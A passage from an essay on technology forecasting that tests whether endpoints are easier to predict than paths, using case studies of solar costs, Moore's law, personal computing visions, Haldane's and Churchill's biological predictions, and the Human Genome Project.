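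The agency's more recent projections are much closer to the trend. In its 2025 *Outlook*, the agency expects solar electricity to become 40 percent cheaper between 2024 and 2035, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency's scenarios average 540 to 650 gigawatts of additions a year. Those additions would raise world capacity from about 2,300 gigawatts to between 8,000 and 9,500, which is roughly two doublings. A 23 percent fall with each doubling would make a total fall of 41 percent.

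### Trend forecasts for many technologies

Solar could be unrepresentative, since it is famous for becoming so cheap. Researchers have therefore tested trend forecasts on many technologies, usually by *hindcasting*. They pick a year in the past, fit a formula only to the data up to that year, and compare its predictions with what happened next.

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law (here, that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year) close behind. Errors grew steadily as the forecasts looked further ahead, according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

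Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies and worked out how large the errors ought to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady yearly trend. The forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If K is the estimated size of a typical shock, the expected squared error is

E[(error/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m comes from the forecaster's slightly wrong estimate of the trend, which adds to the error every year. Farmer and Lafond used *m* = 5 in most of their tests. The formula then gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead, 60 for ten years and 200 for twenty. The square roots of these values imply that the typical twenty-year error is about nine times the one-year error. It would be only about four and a half times if the forecaster knew the true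 trend.

They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years. The errors matched the theory well once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, so a forecaster can know in advance roughly how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be.

However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Nobody could have made that selection in advance, so the test doesn't show whether an engineer in 1965 could have predicted if nuclear power would get cheaper. They also mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

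They also gave only about a 5 percent chance that the price of solar panels in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. If the price had kept falling by 10 percent a year from 82 cents a watt in 2013, it would have reached about 21 cents by 2026, in 2013 money. Joule Post reports that panels in Europe averaged about 11 euro cents a watt in September 2026. In the United States, where new import restrictions were about to take effect, the median price in October was 38.5 US cents, about three times as high because of trade policy.

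Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from two formulas, Wright's and Moore's laws. They generated the formula forecasts using only the data available at the time and checked both sets against costs in 2019. The formulas came closer, and their ranges were more likely to include the true cost. Nearly all the forecasts from both methods were too pessimistic about how fast costs would fall. The study covered only six technologies and one end year, so it can't show that formulas are always more accurate. Formulas also need a record of past costs, which may not exist for a new technology. In that case, experts are often the only source of forecasts, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*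 points out.

Way and colleagues tested the trend method on more than 50 technologies, then used it to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen). They compared three scenarios and found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save many trillions of dollars, even without counting the benefits to the climate. The cost forecasts depend on how much people build. The fast scenario assumes that the main technologies keep up their recent growth for about a decade, which already looks doubtful for solar. The world's stock of panels grew by about 29 percent in 2025, but the latest forecasts are for growth of only about 18 percent in 2026.

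### Beating the official figures at both horizons

For a measured trend like the cost of solar, Barnett's rule holds, and the near future is easier to predict than the far one. Yet a forecaster using the right trend could have predicted both more accurately than the IEA did. Between 2000 and 2010, the world's solar capacity grew by roughly 40 percent a year, to about 40 gigawatts. A forecaster in 2010 could have assumed that this growth would continue.

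| Solar capacity | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 40 percent a year | about 150 GW | about 4,400 GW |
| IEA main scenario, 2010 | about 80 GW | 180 GW |
| Actual | about 180 GW | about 2,300 GW |

The naive forecaster is about 15 percent too low after four years and too high by a factor of almost two after fourteen. The IEA's scenario is too low by a factor of more than two after four years and about thirteen after fourteen. The IEA's figure for 2014 is a linear interpolation between the true 2010 capacity and its figure for 2024.

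It is hard to know which trend to extrapolate. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission could also draw on years of rapid growth, but its projection for 2000 was more than ten times too high.

A forecaster can get a trend nearly right and still get the endpoint wrong. In 2008 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil observed that the use of solar energy was doubling every two years. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, and he said it would then meet all of the world's energy needs. His growth rate was nearly right, since capacity rose from about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2008 to more than 3,000 in early 2026, doubling about every two and a quarter years. But a thousand times 15 gigawatts would generate only about half the electricity the world now uses, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people consume. This case counts against the claim that endpoints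 are easier to forecast than paths.

The IEA made a more cautious forecast of the endpoint. In 2014 it published a plan in which the sun became the world's largest source of electricity by 2050, with 4,600 gigawatts of panels plus power stations that use mirrors to concentrate sunlight. The IEA now forecasts that the world will have that much panel capacity before 2030, but in the plan those panels supplied only 16 percent of electricity. It is still uncertain whether solar will be the largest source by 2050. If midday power is already almost worthless in parts of China, the outcome won't depend on cheaper panels alone, and a forecaster also has to predict battery costs, power line construction and electricity market rules.

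## Computers: shrinking components and the networked pocket machine

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at the American chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast of the path computing would take, estimating how many components would fit on a chip in 1975. The same year, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a forecast of an endpoint, describing how people in 2000 would consult the world's knowledge from a screen on their desk.

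### 65,000 components by 1975

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of transistors and other components on a single piece of silicon. In 1965 chips were new and expensive, and NASA and the American armed forces were almost the only buyers. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that chips would become the cheapest way to build electronics. Adding components to a chip makes each component cheaper, up to the point where too many chips contain a flaw and don't work. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip in 1965, and he expected this lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970.

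To look further ahead, he drew a line through five data points. The earliest was a transistor from 1959, which he counted as a chip with one component, and the latest was a new Fairchild chip with about 64. The number of components had doubled roughly every year, and ten more doublings would bring it to about 65,000. He also checked that these would fit on a chip. Engineers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch.

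How close Moore came depends on which chip one counts. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) used a 1975 memory chip with about 32,000 components, or nine doublings instead of the predicted ten. The chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a design the Electrochemical Society calls well out of the mainstream. The Society calculates that component counts actually doubled every 17 months between 1965 and 1975. At that pace, 64 components become about 8,500 in ten years, roughly an eighth of what Moore predicted. That is still more than hundredfold growth, at a time when many engineers doubted that chips would ever be more than a niche product.

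### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. His yearly doubling meant an increase of about 65,000-fold, so another factor of about 100 must have come from what he called cleverness, mostly in wasting less space between components. CCD chips had hardly any wasted space, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without gains from cleverness, he expected the number of components to double about every two years by the end of the decade.

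The new rate was about right, but growth slowed to it five years earlier than Moore had predicted. He had expected a later slowdown because Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, was about to launch much larger CCD memories. Then engineers discovered that radioactive particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored data, and that CCDs were especially sensitive. Intel never launched the new memories, and growth slowed at once. In 1995, Moore wrote that he should have trusted his calculation, and that he had been misled by "too much information", namely his inside knowledge of the next two products.

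Moore forecast only about ten years ahead, but his revised rate held for much longer. Starting from 32,000 components in 1975, doubling every two years gives about 6 billion in 2010. Nvidia's largest graphics chip that year had about 3 billion.

*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) gives two reasons to be less impressed by the law's accuracy. First, people kept revising the law to suit a changing industry, so it was really several forecasts rather than one. Moore's later graphs also left out the years 1965 to 1968, when chips fell below the line. Second, once companies believed in the trend, they planned their products around it, which helped make it come true. This can't explain the first decade, because Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around his forecast in 1975. By 2002, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, was calling the law "a fundamental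 expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" (Laws, 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). In this respect chips resemble Yudkowsky's drive to the airport more than aircraft or reactors do, because many companies were aiming for the same trend line and any that fell behind had a strong reason to catch up.

### When would the shrinking stop?

Everyone agrees that components must stop shrinking eventually, since they can't be smaller than an atom, but forecasts of when have been poor. In a talk printed in Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*, Gordon Bell, who led computer development at Digital Equipment Corporation, recalls saying in 1972 that chips would improve for six more years and then level off. Moore gave the trend another 10 to 15 years in 2007, according to Engadget's *Gordon Moore predicts end to Moore's law in 10 years*. About two years later he thought silicon had "maybe five" good years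 left, Silicon UK's *Prediction Accurate, 44 Years Later* reports. In STVP's *Betting on the future of Moore's Law*, a colleague who knew Moore for 35 years says he asked him about the law every year, and Moore always said it would die soon.

Bell explains this well. A chip takes about three years to develop, and engineers can see about two products ahead, so whenever you ask them, they can describe about six years of progress and nothing after that.

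Physics seemed to offer a firmer answer. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a rule of optics called the Rayleigh criterion gives the narrowest line they can print:

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture is a measure of the lens, and k depends on the light-sensitive coating and other details. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes how experts used the rule in the late 1970s. They took k to be 1, thought the aperture could not go much above 0.167 because a larger one leaves less room for focusing error, and doubted that anyone could use wavelengths much below 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). This gave a limit of 0.24/0.167, or about 1.4 microns, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to take over within about a decade.

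The rule was correct, but its inputs changed. Lens makers more than doubled the aperture, chemists improved the coatings, and chipmakers learned to work with less room for error. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and again expected to reach it within a few years. Moore wrote in 1995 that he saw no way for conventional optics to print lines finer than 0.18 microns. Chipmakers eventually put water between the lens and the silicon, which raised the aperture to 1.35. With k at about 0.28 and a wavelength of 0.193 microns, they could print lines of 0.04 microns.

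Newcomb made a similar mistake about flight, combining correct geometry with a fixed idea of what a machine would look like. Moore made a better forecast in 1995 by using a limit that engineers couldn't change, the size of the world economy. Chip sales had been about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986, and if the trend continued they would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by 2025 and 100 percent by mid-century. He concluded that growth had to slow, and said he would be surprised if the share rose much above 1 percent. In 2024 it was about 0.6 percent.

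Many warnings that Moore's Law was about to end proved wrong. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson claims a record of 38 to 0 against such predictions. But some trends did end, including the rapid rise in processor speeds. In 2002 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, expected processors to run at 30 gigahertz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz chip by 2004, but ten years later ordinary processors had not reached twice that speed, because faster ones would have overheated.

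The number of components on a chip is still growing, but more slowly. Nvidia's largest single chip went from about 3 billion transistors in 2010 to 104 billion in 2024, a doubling every two and three-quarter years. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the industry's planners forecast in 2010 that the doubling time would lengthen to three years from the end of 2013. At least one forecast of a slowdown was therefore about right. Afifi-Sabet (2026) writes in *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore* that engineers reached silicon's physical limits in the last decade or so. Yet in November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened its next process to chip designers (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). The research institute Imec has a roadmap running to 2038.

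Chips therefore count against the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast. "It will stop someday" was a safe prediction, but it ruled out almost nothing. A more specific endpoint forecast, that light couldn't print lines narrower than 1.4 microns, was wrong by a factor of 35. Moore's forecast of the path was within a factor of two after 35 years.

### From the memex to General Magic

In his 1965 article, Moore also forecast what people would do with chips. He mentioned home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and "personal portable communications equipment". He gave no dates or designs for these, and all of them arrived. But he doesn't seem to have had much faith in the home computer. He later recalled that an Intel engineer had proposed building one years before Apple did, and that he, Moore, saw no point because the only use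 anyone could suggest was storing recipes.

Other people had described such machines in more detail. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, published an article in the Atlantic about a desk he called the *memex*. Its owner would keep books, letters and notes inside it on microfilm, call up any page on a screen, and join related pages into trails for others to follow. Many people regard this as the original vision of the World Wide Web. But the memex wasn't a digital computer and had no connection to other desks, so sharing a trail meant copying it onto more film. Nobody sold a memex, and as Bell says, none of the technology turned out as Bush imagined. The engineer Douglas Engelbart read the article while serving in the Navy. In 1968 he demonstrated a computer system with links between documents and a mouse, but he lost most of his funding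 and staff in the 1970s.

In *Libraries of the Future*, Licklider imagined a desk whose most important part might be the cable connecting it to a network of shared computers. He disliked printed books as a way of storing knowledge and wanted a system that could answer questions from their contents. By 2000 scientists were searching the literature from their desks, but computers that could answer a wide range of questions well came only in the 2020s. He also underestimated how much computing people would do on their own machines. Acting on his ideas worked out well for Licklider, perhaps because he had nothing to sell. He had run the Pentagon office that paid for much of the early research on interactive computing, and his successors there built the ARPANET, from which the internet grew.

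In 1972 Alan Kay, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, proposed the Dynabook, a computer for children the size of a notebook. It would weigh less than four pounds, connect to outside sources of information and cost about $500. Apple's first iPad weighed a pound and a half and cost $499 in 2010, when a dollar bought about a fifth of what it had in 1972. Kay was less accurate about how people would use it. He expected children to learn by writing their own programs, which few tablet owners do. As a stopgap, his colleagues built the Alto, a computer that filled a cabinet under a desk. Xerox began selling a successor in 1981 for more than $16,000 and found few buyers, but Apple and Microsoft later made fortunes from computers with similar windows and icons.

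The MIT Media Lab opened in 1985, and the writer Stewart Brand soon published a book about its projects and its members' expectations. The essayist Gwern Branwen reread it decades later for *Timing Technology*. On every other page he recognised parts of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s, such as fast home internet and powerful computers small enough for a pocket. He also noticed that few of the people in the book became rich. Often they had started a few years too early, and someone not in the book made the money.

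General Magic, which began as a project inside Apple, had almost the same vision. It designed software for a hand-held touchscreen device that would handle messages, appointments and shopping, and Sony began selling one in 1994. Users plugged it into a telephone socket to connect to a private network run by AT&T, just as the public was discovering the web. Few people bought the device, AT&T closed the network in 1996, and General Magic shut down in 2002.

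The forecasts of Bush, Licklider, Kay and General Magic all support the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast than paths, because each was broadly right about how computers would eventually be used and wrong about important parts of the mechanism.

### Right about what, useless about when

Gwern concludes from the example of the Media Lab that forecasters are often right that a technology is possible and that people will want it, but their knowledge is nearly useless because they can't tell when it will be ready. A product that depends on several components fails until all of them are good enough. Virtual reality, for example, needed cheap sensors, small screens and better batteries. No virtual-reality laboratory could have brought about these improvements, which came largely from manufacturers making billions of smartphones.

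Waiting doesn't help much either. A good idea keeps attracting entrepreneurs, so whoever tries at the right moment takes the market, and a cautious forecaster arrives too late. The founders of Pets.com were right that people would buy pet food online, but the company collapsed in 2000. Buying shares doesn't easily solve the problem. Someone who knew in 2000 that a social network would make its founder a billionaire couldn't have bought shares in "social networks", and Facebook didn't exist yet. In 1909 there were 272 car companies. Three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt.

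Gwern thinks such forecasts are more useful to society than to the people who make them. If an idea seems good but keeps failing, investors could try it again after two and a half years, then five, then ten. That limits the losses on a bad idea and still lets investors back a good one when it becomes workable. The history of General Magic suggests that individuals can benefit too, if they get a second chance. Two of its engineers, Tony Fadell and Andy Rubin, went on to help create the iPhone and Android.

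### Forecasts that Bell chose

Gwern may have picked a book because its predictions turned out well. Bell collected predictions in the late 1990s to draw lessons about forecasting, and included several of his own mistakes. The table below lists the predictions with a clear outcome.

| Forecast | True by the date? | True later? |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1960: speech recognition by 1980 | No | Yes |
| US Navy panel, 1969: magnetic-core memory still in production at the end of the 1970s | Barely | No |
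| Ken Olsen, 1977: no market for home computers | No date given | No |
| Irwin Dorros of AT&T, 1981: digital telephone lines (ISDN) everywhere by 1985 | No | No |
| Danny Hillis: computers with very many processors do most scientific computing by 1995 | No | Yes |
| US Department of Energy, mid-1990s: a supercomputer doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second by 2010 | Yes, in 2008 | Yes |
| Bell, 1996: videophones in wide use by 2001 | No | Yes |
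| Nicholas Negroponte of the Media Lab: a billion web users by 2000 | No | Yes, around 2005 |

Four of the eight forecasts were wrong by their date and came true later, which fits Gwern's argument. But this is weak evidence that endpoints are easier to forecast, since any dated forecast is easier to satisfy if the date is dropped. The four cases do show that the forecasters expected change too early. Bell says he is usually too optimistic by a factor of two, and he advises betting against optimists in the short term. He bet Negroponte $1,000 that there wouldn't be a billion web users by the end of 2000, when there were about 400 million.

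Bell's collection also has problems. It begins with the story that Thomas Watson of IBM saw a world market for "maybe five computers" in 1943, but nobody has found a record of Watson saying it. Olsen's defenders say he meant a computer that would run the whole house.

### The endpoints that didn't arrive

Gwern discusses survivorship bias mainly as it affects companies. People remember Google and forget the search engines that failed before it. The same bias affects visions of the future.

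The same people and companies also got endpoints wrong. Moore was sure that CCD memories were coming. Henderson reports that IBM spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography and never used it for mass production. Extreme ultraviolet, the technique that did replace ordinary light, is closely related to X-ray lithography. Chipmakers had expected it as early as 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, and began using it in volume around 2019. AT&T's digital lines had few uses when they were new, and by the time people wanted to connect their computers, the lines were too slow for video.

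All of these forecasts named a particular device or technique. The people who foresaw the networked personal machine instead described what it would do, so they were right even though it used silicon rather than microfilm and the internet rather than AT&T's network. That makes their success less surprising, but they could still have been wrong. As late as 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had used computer networks for years, argued in his book *Silicon Snake Oil* that the internet's promoters were badly wrong about shopping, newspapers and schools.

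Forecasting a use instead of a mechanism doesn't guarantee success either. In 2005 Negroponte launched a project to give a $100 laptop to every child in the developing world, hoping to distribute more than 100 million within a few years. The laptop cost nearly twice as much as planned, and the project delivered about three million. Virtual reality, one of Gwern's examples, is still unresolved. He traces the idea to the 1950s and treats the Oculus headset as a sign that its time had come. Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion. Since 2020 the company's division for virtual and augmented reality has lost more than $70 billion, and most people still don't own a headset.

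## Biology: artificial wombs, the human genome and gene therapy

In February 1923, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane presented an early version of the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast than paths to a Cambridge discussion society. He said that a chemist of the late seventeenth century who tried to predict the uses of chemistry would have made many laughable mistakes, but would have been sure, correctly, that people would use it somehow. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, thought it "almost hopeless" to predict in detail how science would change human life, but he still made detailed predictions, including dates.

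### Children grown outside the body

The dates come from an imaginary essay that a "rather stupid" undergraduate reads to his supervisor 150 years later. In it, a scientist grows a pig outside its mother's body in 1940, and two others produce the first child this way in 1951. They keep a woman's ovary alive in a fluid, fertilise its eggs and support the embryos for nine months, a process Haldane called *ectogenesis*. France is producing 60,000 children a year this way by 1968. By the undergraduate's time, about 2073, fewer than 30 percent of children in Britain are "born of woman".

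Haldane's invented student essay is close to fiction, like Wells's novel about atomic bombs. But Haldane added in his own voice that biology would probably develop roughly this way, and that recent experiments already foreshadowed every practical advance he had predicted. Biologists had moved rabbit embryos from one female to another and kept some alive in serum for a few days.

The first step took much longer than he expected. In 1951, the year of his imaginary child, two biologists discovered that sperm can't fertilise an egg until they have spent some hours in the female body or in similar conditions. In 1969, Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs in a dish. Leon Kass's *Babies by Means of In Vitro Fertilization* (1972) quotes a news report that the first baby might arrive by the end of 1970. The doctors never implanted that embryo, and Louise Brown, the first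 child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in July 1978.

Most of this delay came from the science, but ethical objections added to it. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards in 1971, partly on ethical grounds. Kass, a physician, wanted doctors to stop trying to produce a birth until they had shown that the method was safe, beginning with monkeys. He noted that only 4 percent of the mouse eggs that started the process had become live young.

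But Louise Brown's mother carried her for nine months, which Haldane had predicted nobody would need to do. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia came closer to his prediction. They delivered lambs by caesarean when they were about as developed as a human fetus at 23 weeks, and sealed each one in a bag of artificial amniotic fluid. The lamb's own heart pumped its blood through the umbilical cord to a device that added oxygen. The lambs lived and grew in the bags for up to four weeks. The team wants to use the bag for babies born extremely early, and in 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed what evidence a human trial would need.

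At the other end of pregnancy, scientists have grown human embryos in a dish for about 13 days, stopping because law or professional rules in many countries set a 14-day limit. Nobody has a substitute for the womb during the roughly 20 weeks in between. For most of this time the fetus is too small for the Philadelphia device, and it needs a placenta to feed it and remove its waste. Haldane's essay does say that supporting the embryo was the harder problem, but his imagined scientists solve it in four years.

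More than 500,000 babies a year, about 0.4 percent of the world's births, are now conceived through IVF and similar techniques. In France the figure is under 30,000, so even if IVF counts as half of ectogenesis, Haldane's number for 1968 is still too high by a factor of two. Ignoring the dates, his claim that ectogenesis is feasible remains open, but his claim about its adoption was wrong by 1968 and looks very unlikely to come true by 2073.

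He was also wrong about why people would want the technology. In the essay, governments adopt it because birth rates have fallen below death rates, and they allow only a few superior men and women to become ancestors of the next generation. The undergraduate credits this selection with better music, fewer thefts and the survival of civilisation. Deaths now outnumber births in the European Union, but no government produces children in response. The demand for IVF came mainly from couples who wanted a child of their own.

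### The same author on wind power

Haldane was far too cautious about energy. He thought that in four hundred years England might be covered with rows of metal windmills feeding a high-voltage grid. On windy days, power stations would use the surplus to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then liquefy the gases and store them in huge underground tanks. In calm weather, they would recombine the gases in engines or, more probably, in "oxidation cells", now called fuel cells.

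Wind took a century to supply about 30 percent of Britain's electricity. The hydrogen stores are still mostly plans, and Britain burns natural gas when the wind drops. Haldane expected people to build the windmills because coal was running out, but they built them because of falling costs and concern about the climate. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 with plenty of coal still in the ground. Haldane also doubted, on thermodynamic grounds that he didn't explain, that nuclear energy would ever be profitable, but commercial reactors were running about thirty years later.

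Haldane's lecture put wind power about three hundred years too late and ectogenesis at least 75 years too early. The wind forecast favours the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast, because he was right that people would draw a large part of their power from the wind but wrong about the date and the motive. The ectogenesis forecast doesn't favour it, because by its dates he got both the endpoint and the path wrong.

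### Chicken without the chicken

Haldane predicted that within 120 years factories would make a complete diet from simple chemicals, which would turn farming into a luxury. In *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), Winston Churchill predicted that within fifty years people would "escape the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" for its breast or wing, and would grow the parts separately. Smithsonian Magazine's *Winston Churchill Imagined the Lab-Grown Hamburger* dates the first such product to 2013, 32 years after Churchill's deadline.

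It was a beef burger, which a Dutch team had assembled from thousands of tiny strands of muscle for about $330,000. Churchill had expected the method to come from better knowledge of hormones. Hormones and similar growth signals matter, but the hard part is growing enormous numbers of cells cheaply in sterile tanks. A breast or a wing is even harder to grow than mince, because thick tissue needs a blood supply.

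Singapore allowed the sale of cultured chicken in 2020 and the United States in 2023, but only a few restaurants and shops have sold it. Regulation explains little of the first eighty years of delay, because there was no product to regulate. It matters more now that Italy and several American states have banned cultured meat. Churchill was right that the technology was feasible, but it arrived 32 years later than he predicted, and he has so far been wrong about its adoption.

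Churchill was not alone in predicting artificial wombs, either. Mental Floss' *Winston Churchill's 1932 Predictions for 50 Years Hence* quotes him as having "little doubt" that the whole cycle leading to a child's birth could take place in artificial surroundings.

### The genome, two years early

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Francis Collins, who ran the American institute that led the work, recalls in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999) that when planning began in 1988, the planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion. Work began in October 1990, so the project was due to finish in 2005. Nobody yet had tools powerful enough for the job, and Collins, McKusick and Jegalian admit in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that there was very little reason at the time to be confident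 about the date.

The planners set intermediate goals, and the researchers kept beating them. They published a map of genetic landmarks a year early, with four to six times the detail that the plan required. In 1998 the leaders moved the finish forward to 2003. They announced a working draft in June 2000 and, as Collins, in *A genome story*, records, completed the reference sequence on 14 April 2003. The project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 money. (The "complete" sequence lacked about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that other researchers finished in 2022.)

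This is much better timing than anyone managed for flight or fusion, partly because the basic method already existed. Frederick Sanger had worked out how to read DNA in the 1970s, and the project used his chemistry throughout, with steadily better machines. The project also had a budget and, after 1998, a private competitor. Its leaders were forecasting their own work, which is easier than forecasting other people's.

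They were less accurate about what they would find. Collins told his audience in 1999 that humans have about 80,000 genes, but the current count of protein-coding genes is about 20,000.

Sequencing costs fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, according to Collins (2010) in *Has the revolution arrived?*. That is several times the fall in the cost of solar panels over more than half a century. Collins expected sequencing a whole genome to cost less than $1,000 within three to five years, and the price reached roughly that level in about 2015.

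### John, aged 23, in 2010

In the 1999 lecture, Collins also imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John is 23, smokes a pack a day and has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. Fifteen genetic tests show that his risk is 2.5 times the usual level for coronary artery disease, four times for colon cancer and six times for lung cancer, but low for prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Each result depends on one, two or three genes. The doctor prescribes drugs that suit John's DNA and bring his heart risk down to normal, and John gives up smoking because of his lung cancer result.

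John's tests never arrived because common diseases turned out to involve far more genes, with much smaller effects, than expected. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected five to ten genes, or perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. Researchers have since linked type 2 diabetes to more than 600 places in the genome.

A simplified calculation shows why this ruins the test. Suppose 100 variants affect a disease, half the population carries each one, and each multiplies the risk by 1.1. The typical person carries 50 of them. The standard deviation is √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so about two-thirds of people carry between 45 and 55, and their risks lie between

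1.1⁻⁵ = 0.62 and 1.1⁵ = 1.61

times the typical risk. Someone needs 60 variants to reach 2.6 times the typical risk, which is John's result for heart disease, and only about 3 people in 100 have that many. To reach six times, John's result for lung cancer, a person needs 69. About one in 10,000 has them. Most people who took such a test would learn that their risk is fairly ordinary. Each variant is also hard to find in the first place, because an effect of 10 percent only shows up in studies of many thousands of patients.

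*The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010), a blog post on Collins's record, makes the simpler objection that John already knew from his family history that he was at risk of heart disease. It adds that Collins had invented John and could have given him any results, yet chose one that the doctor could have obtained by asking.

Collins knew in 1999 that a gene alone might predict little. He thought it too early to screen the population for haemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron, because many people with the relevant mutation never become ill. The disease otherwise looked ideal for testing, since it affects about one in 300 people of northern European descent, a single mutation causes most cases, and doctors can prevent the damage by regularly drawing blood.

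### Scoring the forecasts for 2010 and 2020

Collins and McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, expected genetic prediction of disease and drug responses to enter mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". Their later version with Jegalian has separate predictions for 2010 and 2020. Collins also kept a slide with six predictions for 2010. The last row of the table comes from Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*, a news item about another of his forecasts.

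| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human sequence | 2005, later 2003 | Met in 2003 |
| Risk tests for a dozen or more common conditions | 2010 | On sale, but most predicted little |
| Many family doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | A few did |
| American ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Passed in 2008, for health insurance and employment |
| Genetic tests standard before prescribing many drugs | 2020 | Standard for some cancer drugs and a few others |
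| New gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | Not for these, though some for high cholesterol and cystic fibrosis |
| Molecular profile of every tumour | 2020 | Common for some advanced cancers, far from universal |
| Average lifespan of 90 | 2030 | About 79 in the United States in 2024 |

In 2010 Collins judged that all six predictions on his slide had come true, with some caveats. The three not in the table were that people could reduce their risk of several of the conditions tested for, that couples would widely be able to test embryos before implantation, and that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. The blog post gave these three little credit because doctors had already been testing embryos for inherited diseases before the project finished, the advice for people at risk of diabetes was still diet and exercise, and forecasting unequal access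 to medicine "isn't exactly a challenge".

Collins's six predictions were also much weaker than his story about John. A prediction that "many" doctors will "begin" something can come true without patients noticing. He conceded that the effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest, that the project had not directly affected most people's health care, and that researchers had found only a small part of the inherited risk of common diseases. He cited what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones.

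His best forecasts were about cancer. He and his co-authors picked out an experimental leukaemia drug, STI-571, that blocks the product of one abnormal gene. Regulators approved it in 2001 as Gleevec, and it turned a usually fatal leukaemia into one that most patients live with for many years.

The genome is therefore a counterexample to the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast than paths. Both the milestone and the medical results had predicted dates, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The project's leaders reached the milestone two years early, while most of the medicine was late or incomplete. The main weakness of the counterexample is that the leaders were planning the sequence as much as forecasting it. Genomics may still transform medicine eventually, but Anne Buchanan pointed out in a comment under the blog post that no one can be held to account for a promise whose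 benefits are always far in the future.

The delay came mostly from the science. Regulators stopped one company, 23andMe, from selling health reports for about two years from 2013, but anyone could buy such tests before then, and they predicted little. Doctors and insurers had few reasons to want a test that didn't change the treatment.

Broader forecasts about disease have done worse. In the 1960s, Time's *The Futurists* reported that nearly all experts expected bacterial and viral diseases to be virtually wiped out by 2000, and that heart disease would probably be gone too. Haldane's undergraduate describes medicine abolishing infectious disease in most of the world soon after 1958. Smallpox did disappear, but in 2000 AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria together killed about four million people, and heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States.

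### What Friedmann and Roblin foresaw

The liver uses a chain of enzymes to turn poisonous ammonia into urea. A child who inherits a fault in one of these enzymes can suffer brain damage or die. Doctors have tried gene therapy on three of the closely related diseases that these faults cause, in 1970, 1999 and 2025, with very different results.

The 1970 patients were two German children who lacked the enzyme arginase. Doctors injected them with a rabbit virus, because infected rabbit skin makes extra arginase and laboratory workers exposed to the virus had unusually low levels of arginine, which arginase breaks down. The injections didn't help. Friedmann and Roblin called the attempt premature in *Gene Therapy for Human Genetic Disease?* in March 1972. The virus probably carried no arginase gene and only stimulated the rabbit's own, so it could not help children who had no working copy of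 the gene.

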